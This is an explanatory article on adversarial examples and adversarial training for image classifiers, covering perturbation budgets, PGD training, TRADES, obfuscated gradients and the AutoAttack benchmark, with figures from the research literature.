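# Adversarial training of image classifiers with recomputed perturbations, synthetic data and scale

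## Adversarial examples and the meaning of robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. A typical example is a photograph that looks the same as the original to a person but gets a different label from an image classifier. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the classifier on altered images and recomputes the alterations as the classifier changes. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each of them within a fixed limit.

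### What an image classifier computes

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. In the common 8-bit format, every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image from CIFAR-10, the small dataset used for most results on robust accuracy, is 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Researchers usually divide each value by 255, which gives a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

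A classifier takes this list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "ship" or "frog". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the list through many layers of multiplication and addition with simple non-linear steps in between. The network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The last layer produces a score for every class, a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

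Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong an answer is. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at a probability of 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into the loss, and each slope is how fast the loss rises when that number increases slightly. Training uses the slopes for the weights to shift each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation also works if the weights are fixed and the image varies. It then gives 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, which show which way to shift each value to make the classifier's answer worse.

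### The first reports

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they studied. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich". Until then, it had seemed safe to assume that a tiny change to a correctly classified image would not change its classification.

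Random noise harms accuracy far less than deliberate changes to an image do. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters much more than its size. The altered images also fooled other networks. A second network misclassified 20.3% of the digits altered to fool one small network, but made no errors on digits with larger random noise.

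A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny changes add up. The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have an average absolute value of m and an attacker moves each of n input values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights are equally large, the typical total is only about 1.7m. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of input values, and images have many.

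Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on real networks. In their most famous example, shifting each pixel value by 0.007 caused the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet to label a panda as a gibbon. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with a larger ε of 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

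The theory assumes that a network behaves like a single linear function near an image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many different linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The sum above is still a good explanation of why high dimension favours the attacker, but it describes a deep network's behaviour poorly.

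In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric account instead. They sampled the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and found that these images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. If the region for "cat" fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the class regions had fewer dimensions, which fits the account but doesn't show which causes the other.

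### Threat models and the perturbation budget

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls this specification the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In the standard image benchmarks, the attacker only has to make the classifier output any wrong label.

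The benchmarks assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the complete network, including its weights. A black-box attacker can't see inside the network and can at most send it queries. The white-box assumption follows an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A classifier that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

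The perturbation budget, ε, defines the attacker's capability by limiting the size of the perturbation. Size is usually measured by the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change in the perturbation. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all 3,072 changes.

The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Each of an image's 3,072 values may move up or down by at most 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of its range, and all of them may move at once. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because the result must still be an image. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes this condition in its definition of the allowed set. Even if the attacker can use only whole steps, most values have 17 possible settings, so an image has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted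 versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

The usual ℓ2 budget on the same dataset is 0.5, on the scale from 0 to 1. The attacker can change a single colour value by half its range, or change every value equally by a little over 2/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation that uses its full 8/255 everywhere has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so the two budgets allow quite different attacks.

Neither norm realistically describes how people attack classifiers. Someone trying to get an image past a filter can crop it, rotate it or draw on it. Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the wider sense.

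### Datasets, synthetic images and networks

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, spread evenly over ten classes: plane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but splits them into 100 classes of 600, so a classifier has far fewer examples of each class to learn from. The version of ImageNet used in robustness research has 1,000 classes of full-size photographs. Networks commonly take these as input at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values across the three colour channels.

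The table uses the budgets that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set for its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. These budgets come from earlier work, which chose them to be small enough that an image's true label should stay the same. The last column gives the best clean accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for any classifier, with no robustness required.

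| Dataset | Classes | Values per image | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Best ordinary clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 91.00% |

CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for high robust accuracy, and the ten highest entries on its leaderboard all use networks that also trained on synthetic images. The best of these images come from diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real images and having a network learn to remove it. The trained model then generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step.

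The standard measure of synthetic image quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A separate network converts every synthetic and real image into a list of features, and the FID is the distance between the statistics of the two sets, so lower is better. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran one diffusion model and obtained an FID of 35.54 with five steps, 2.48 with ten and 1.82 with twenty. Because the FID describes a set as a whole, a set with a low FID can still contain images that are poor pictures of their class.

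Most of the classifiers on CIFAR-10 are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). These are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width, so WideResNet-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers, each ten times as wide as in the original residual networks. It has about 36.5 million weights, according to *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018). WideResNet-70-16, which several of the most robust classifiers use, has 267 million.

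Vision transformers (ViTs) compete with convolutional networks on ImageNet. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues cut an image into square patches and fed them as a sequence to a transformer, the architecture already standard for text (*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, 2020). A 224-by-224 image becomes a sequence of 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

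A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gives the correct label for every perturbation within the budget. With f for the classifier, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a perturbation:

robust accuracy = the share of test images with f(x + δ) = y for all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

No change at all is also a permitted perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

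The last row of the CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench is an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained without any defence. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, meaning that it labels 9,478 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Its robust accuracy is 0.0%, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make it misclassify every one of those images. Random guessing among the ten classes would get about 10% right. The first row is a much larger network trained with adversarial training and 300 million synthetic images, and it has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

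Clean and robust accuracy both matter, because a classifier can be perfectly stable and still useless. One that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10%, which no attack can lower. Real defences also lower clean accuracy. Bunzel counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 budget. Their clean accuracy averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

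Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, because the definition covers every permitted perturbation and there are far too many to try. Croce and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so in practice it can't be solved at scale. Researchers run attacks instead. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but if the attack fails, the image is counted as robust even though some other perturbation might have worked. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can only lower the measured value.

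Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, and stronger attacks can lower it considerably. One entry on RobustBench scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, but 64.20% once evaluators added perturbations computed on a related network. Another fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they gave the attacks more attempts. The undefended network already scores zero, so stronger attacks can't lower its score.

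Certified methods, unlike attacks, give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. One small network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks not trained for certification, the provable figure is often far too low to be informative, and RobustBench ranks networks only by their accuracy under attack.

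### Why CIFAR-10 remains in use

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and ordinary classifiers label them almost perfectly. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) justifies using them on the grounds that the dataset is small enough to experiment with. Small size matters more in robustness research than elsewhere because every attacked image requires extra computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cites this extra computation and reports ImageNet experiments on only ten training images per class. CIFAR-10 also offers many earlier results for comparison, since it accounts for 118 of the 186 robust models in Bunzel's count.

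The better reason is that the problem is still open. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a "toy" problem, with a clear goal, a simple limit on the attacker and results that are easy to measure, and note that it remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if a defence is out of reach for small images in ten classes, it may be impractical for general-purpose models. Failure on CIFAR-10 is a bad sign for harder tasks, but success on its images, which have 3,072 values each, does not show that a method will work on images with 150,528.

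## Recomputing the perturbation at every training step

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, but ordinary training lowers the loss only on unaltered images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017, final version 2018), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues defined the training loss as the loss under the worst perturbation of each image. Most later robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 build on this paper.

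### The min-max objective

Write θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, with x, y, δ and ε as before. The training problem is then:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is an attack on a network whose weights stay fixed. The minimum outside is training, which changes the weights to lower the loss the attack reached. Problems of this form are much older than deep learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald.

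With cross-entropy, a loss below 0.69 means the classifier gives the correct class a probability above one half, and so labels the image correctly. If the inner maximum, the highest loss within the budget, is below 0.69 for an image, no permitted perturbation can change that image's label. But computing the exact inner maximum is as infeasible as computing exact robust accuracy, so training relies on attacks that approximate it.

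The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. An ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel value move by the full ε regardless of its slope, so the attack needs only the sign of each slope. FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image changes, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε.

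Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is equivalent to descending the negative of the loss.

### One training step

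With the common CIFAR-10 settings of ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten attack steps, one training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Add a random amount between −8/255 and +8/255 to each colour value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
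4. Project: pull back to the edge of the budget any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original.
5. Clip: raise any value below 0 to 0 and lower any value above 1 to 1.
6. Repeat the last three operations until the attack has taken ten steps.
7. Compute the loss on the attacked images and update the weights once to lower it.
8. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

A colour value of 120 may again range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the slope is positive, the first two steps take it to 125 and 127. The third would take it to 129, so the projection puts it back to 128. If the slope later turns negative because the other values have changed, the value goes back down. Ten steps of 2 cover 20, which is enough to cross the whole range of 16 from any starting point. Mądry and colleagues themselves used seven steps, which cover 14.

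The random start gives each image a different attack every time it comes up in training. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in attacking an image from several starting points within one batch, because the next pass through the data would supply a new one. Each batch needs eleven gradient computations, ten for the attack and one for the update, compared with one in ordinary training. A lot of later work tries to reduce this extra computation.

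### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, but the objective contains a maximum over perturbations, and the worst perturbation depends on the weights. It isn't obvious that a gradient step that ignores this dependence reduces the objective.

Mądry and colleagues justify it with a classic result in optimisation, Danskin's theorem. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over all permitted δ. If g has a continuous gradient in θ and a single δ* attains the maximum, then

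∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*), with both gradients taken with respect to θ

In other words, one can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and differentiate as usual.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows why this works. Its score is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a positive score means the label +1. Let the weights be (1, −2), the correct label +1 and ε = 0.1. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), which lowers the score by 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If the second weight changes to −2.1, the same perturbation is still the worst one, and it lowers the score by 0.31. For a small enough change in the weights, a fixed perturbation lowers the score as much as a recomputed one would.

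Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Many use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. Both have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training practically never lands on one.

PGD also finds only local maxima. They argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. This is a weaker claim than progress against an attacker with the full budget. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack is inexact, and relies on the method's good results in practice. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a convergence guarantee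 for approximate maxima, but it needs a criterion for how close the attack is to the maximum and three further assumptions.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows by counterexample that such a step can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. The corollary's proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. The loss can also rise in the opposite direction, because a different perturbation may become the worst one.

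Suppose perturbations A and B cause the same loss, and the gradients with respect to two weights are (1, 0) at A and (−1, 1) at B. A step of 0.1 against the gradient at A changes the weights by (−0.1, 0). This lowers the loss at A by 0.1 but raises the loss at B by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. A mixture of 60% of the first gradient and 40% of the second is (0.2, 0.4), and a step against it lowers both losses equally. Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy based on this principle. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it, the method collects a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the best combination of their gradients.

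Even without such ties, alternating between attack and update is not guaranteed to converge in general. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it may fail to converge for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model. The failure comes from the alternating procedure, since the same game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is provably robust.

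In practice, the simple update works better than the theory can explain. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still does better than their corrected method on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation (a standard layer that rescales a network's intermediate values). They also acknowledge that current theory can't explain why.

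### Why stored perturbations go stale

Danskin's theorem covers only a small change in the weights. Over thousands of training updates, a perturbation that was once the worst may become nearly harmless. With batches of 128 images, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training set takes 391 updates, so a perturbation saved from the previous pass would be several hundred updates old.

In the linear classifier, a stored perturbation can become less effective when the weights change. With weights (1, −2), the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), which lowers the score by 0.3. If training changes the weights to (1, 0.5), the stored perturbation lowers the score by only 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, while a fresh one, (−0.1, −0.1), lowers it by 0.15. For an image with a score of 0.1, the stored perturbation reduces the score to 0.05 and leaves the label correct, but the fresh one reduces it to −0.05 and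 makes the label wrong.

Stored perturbations therefore make progress look greater than it is. In this example, the damage from the stored perturbation fell by five sixths, but the damage an attacker can do only halved. If the second weight had changed to +2 instead, the stored perturbation would have raised the score by 0.1, making the image easier to classify, but a fresh one would still have lowered it by 0.3. Training on stored perturbations would reward this change even though it brought no robustness.

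Goodfellow and colleagues had already recomputed perturbations during training in 2014. Their loss gave equal weight to the original image and its FGSM version, and they described the method as continually updating the adversarial examples to match the current network. For a linear classifier, the damage from a recomputed perturbation depends only on ε and the sizes of the weights, so training can reduce it only by shrinking the weights, not by flipping their signs.

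On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the method lowered a network's error rate on white-box FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. Noise that randomly moved each pixel up or down by the full ε gave an error rate of 86.2%, and noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε gave 90.4%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

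These results came from the same single-step attack that the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later trained a wide network on FGSM images from CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0.0% against PGD but 95.1% against FGSM, which was higher than its 90.3% on clean images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbations, and these are so limited in variety that the network can learn to recognise them, an effect called label leaking. Recomputing the perturbation at every step is therefore not enough if the attack is weak.

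A stored perturbation can still be a useful starting point. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes variants that start an attack from the previous batch's perturbation, or from the same image's perturbation in the previous pass. They then compute a new gradient against the current weights, so the final perturbation is at least partly new.

### Perturbations from fixed networks

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) took some of the perturbations from other networks that stay fixed during training. They did this to prevent a failure of single-step training in which a network lowers its loss on FGSM images without becoming robust. The network bends its loss surface near each image so that the gradient no longer points to a harmful perturbation, which weakens the attack but leaves the network vulnerable. It cannot weaken perturbations from the fixed networks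 in this way.

The researchers trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/256. Half the images in each batch carried single-step perturbations, computed from either the network being trained or one of a few fixed networks trained separately. The attack was a variant of FGSM that moves an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The fixed networks' gradients never change, so developers can compute them once for the whole training set. The method therefore takes less computation than computing every perturbation from the current network.

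The table gives results for Inception v3, a convolutional network. The black-box column shows the highest error rate among attacks transferred from three other networks that were not used in training.

| Source of training perturbations | Clean error | White-box single-step error | Worst black-box error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| The network itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
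| Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The fixed networks helped against black-box attacks but slightly reduced clean accuracy. A larger network trained the same way placed first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 defence competition that used black-box attacks.

The method did badly against white-box attackers. Adding the third fixed network raised the single-step error from 30.0% to 43.3%, because a smaller share of the training perturbations came from the network itself. Tramèr and colleagues report that error rates under multi-step attacks, and under single-step attacks that begin with a random move, were similar to those of the network trained only on its own perturbations, which had an error of 64.8% under the latter attack. Mądry and colleagues also note that PGD reliably fools networks trained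 on transferred perturbations.

Like stored perturbations, those computed on a fixed network don't change as the classifier's weights change. Training on them helps against an attacker who also has to compute perturbations on other networks, but an attacker who knows the classifier's current weights can search for weak directions that the fixed networks' perturbations didn't cover.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

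Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST, allowing the attack to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training attack took 40 steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, the same network had 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% accuracy against FGSM. After adversarial training, it had 98.8% clean accuracy, 95.6% against FGSM and 93.2% against a 40-step PGD attack. Their strongest attack, with 100 steps and 20 random starts per image, reduced accuracy to 89.3%.

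MNIST is an unusually easy case because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Tramèr and colleagues found that only about 6% of the pixels in an average digit lie between 0.2 and 0.8. When they rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing it to a network that had no adversarial training, a white-box multi-step attack with a budget of 0.3 caused at most 11.4% error. Mądry and colleagues found that their own network had learned something similar. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each of those did little more than set pixels below a threshold to zero. Their MNIST accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well their method works on photographs, which have no such simple fix.

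On CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. They trained each network separately on unaltered, FGSM and PGD images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The PGD columns give accuracy against white-box PGD attacks with 7 and 20 steps.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
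| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Only PGD training gave substantial accuracy against PGD. The wide network was 45.8% accurate against 20 steps of PGD, which Mądry and colleagues called far from satisfactory. Black-box attacks did less damage, leaving it 64.2% accurate when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained on unaltered images.

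They found that robust classification needs a network with more capacity, meaning that it can represent more complicated functions, than ordinary classification does. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of permitted images around the data points, not just the points themselves, and the boundary between the boxes can be far more complicated. On MNIST they started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify digits from unaltered images, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. As capacity grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

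On CIFAR-10, the wider network gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy under PGD training but only 2.1 points against the 20-step attack. In this comparison, extra width mostly recovered clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to do better, but two network sizes are too few to show how far the trend continues.

### PGD as the strongest first-order attack

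A first-order attack uses only gradients of the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find much higher losses than PGD does. If they are right, training a network to withstand PGD is enough to make it withstand every other first-order attack.

As evidence, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget for five images from each dataset and recorded the final loss. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This held for networks with and without adversarial training, though the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

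Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their searches can't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss. Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they change the label, since a small difference can be enough to cross the boundary between two classes. On MNIST, accuracy under their own attack fell from 93.2% to 90.4% when they increased the number of random starts from one to twenty. One run of PGD is therefore a weaker test than the conjecture might suggest, and the stronger attacks in AutoAttack later lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy too.

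### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images, and it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They split the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across a class boundary. For the wide network in the table above, the natural error is 12.7% and the boundary error under the 20-step attack is 41.5%, for a total of 54.2%.

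A toy example shows that the two parts can conflict. The inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, with labels that alternate from one strip to the next. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same label everywhere has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

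Their loss, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the form that later work such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses, it is:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) denotes the class probabilities the network assigns to x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the prediction under attack. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and compared the two predictions with cross-entropy, which gives the attacker the same objective as KL.

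Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence, taken from the clean prediction to the attacked one, is 0.23. The total is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. At the higher setting, nearly all the loss comes from the change in the prediction, so training mainly reduces that change. The loss of Mądry and colleagues, which is the cross-entropy on the attacked image alone, would be 0.51.

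The training step follows almost the same order as before, but the attack raises the divergence instead of the loss against the label. The two predictions are equal at the original image, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise before the first gradient step. The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be computed for unlabeled images.

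One experiment measured the effect of β by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacking each trained network with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. A further increase to 5 added only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, the same changes in β hardly affected clean accuracy, which stayed above 99%.

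For their main comparison with the 2018 loss, Zhang and colleagues used WideResNet-34-10 and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES with β = 1 was better on both, at 88.64% and 49.14%. With β = 6, clean accuracy fell to 84.92% and robust accuracy rose to 56.61%, 9.6 points higher than with the 2018 loss. A 1,000-step attack lowered this robust accuracy only to 56.43%.

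The loss may not account for the whole gain, because Zhang and colleagues also trained with ten attack steps, where Mądry and colleagues had used seven. On MNIST, TRADES and the 2018 loss scored almost the same, at 96.07% and 96.01%. The reported scores also depended heavily on the attack. The β = 6 network that kept 56.61% under PGD scored 61.38% under DeepFool and 81.24% under C&W.

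## How AutoAttack and RobustBench measure robustness

The TRADES network with β = 6 scored between 56% and 81% depending on the attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so two defences can be compared fairly only if they are tested with equally strong attacks. For years, most researchers tested their own defences with PGD or a weaker attack, and many of the figures they published turned out to be far too high.

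### Defences that hide their gradients

Networks trained on single-step attacks can end up with gradients that don't point towards harmful perturbations. Other defences have this effect by design. For example, a defence might round each colour value to one of a few levels before it classifies the image. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. An attacker can still change the label by pushing enough values across a rounding threshold.

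Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called such gradients obfuscated and described three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence uses rounding. Stochastic gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run is unreliable for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that apply a network repeatedly, which can make the gradients extremely small or extremely large.

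They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The attacks replaced any step that had no usable gradient with a smooth approximation, and averaged over many runs when a defence was random. The four of these seven defences that were for CIFAR-10 kept only 0% to 9% accuracy on their own. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47%.

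Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Something is probably wrong if a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. It is also suspicious if an attack gets no better with a larger budget, or still fails on some images with an unlimited one. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence can pass the checklist and still get its score from obfuscated gradients.

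The more demanding test is an adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence. Almost no defences faced one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from major conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences' developers had already tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused attacks built for earlier defences. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were usually simpler than the developers' attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

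### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing any settings, so a leaderboard can use it to test every entry in the same way. Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

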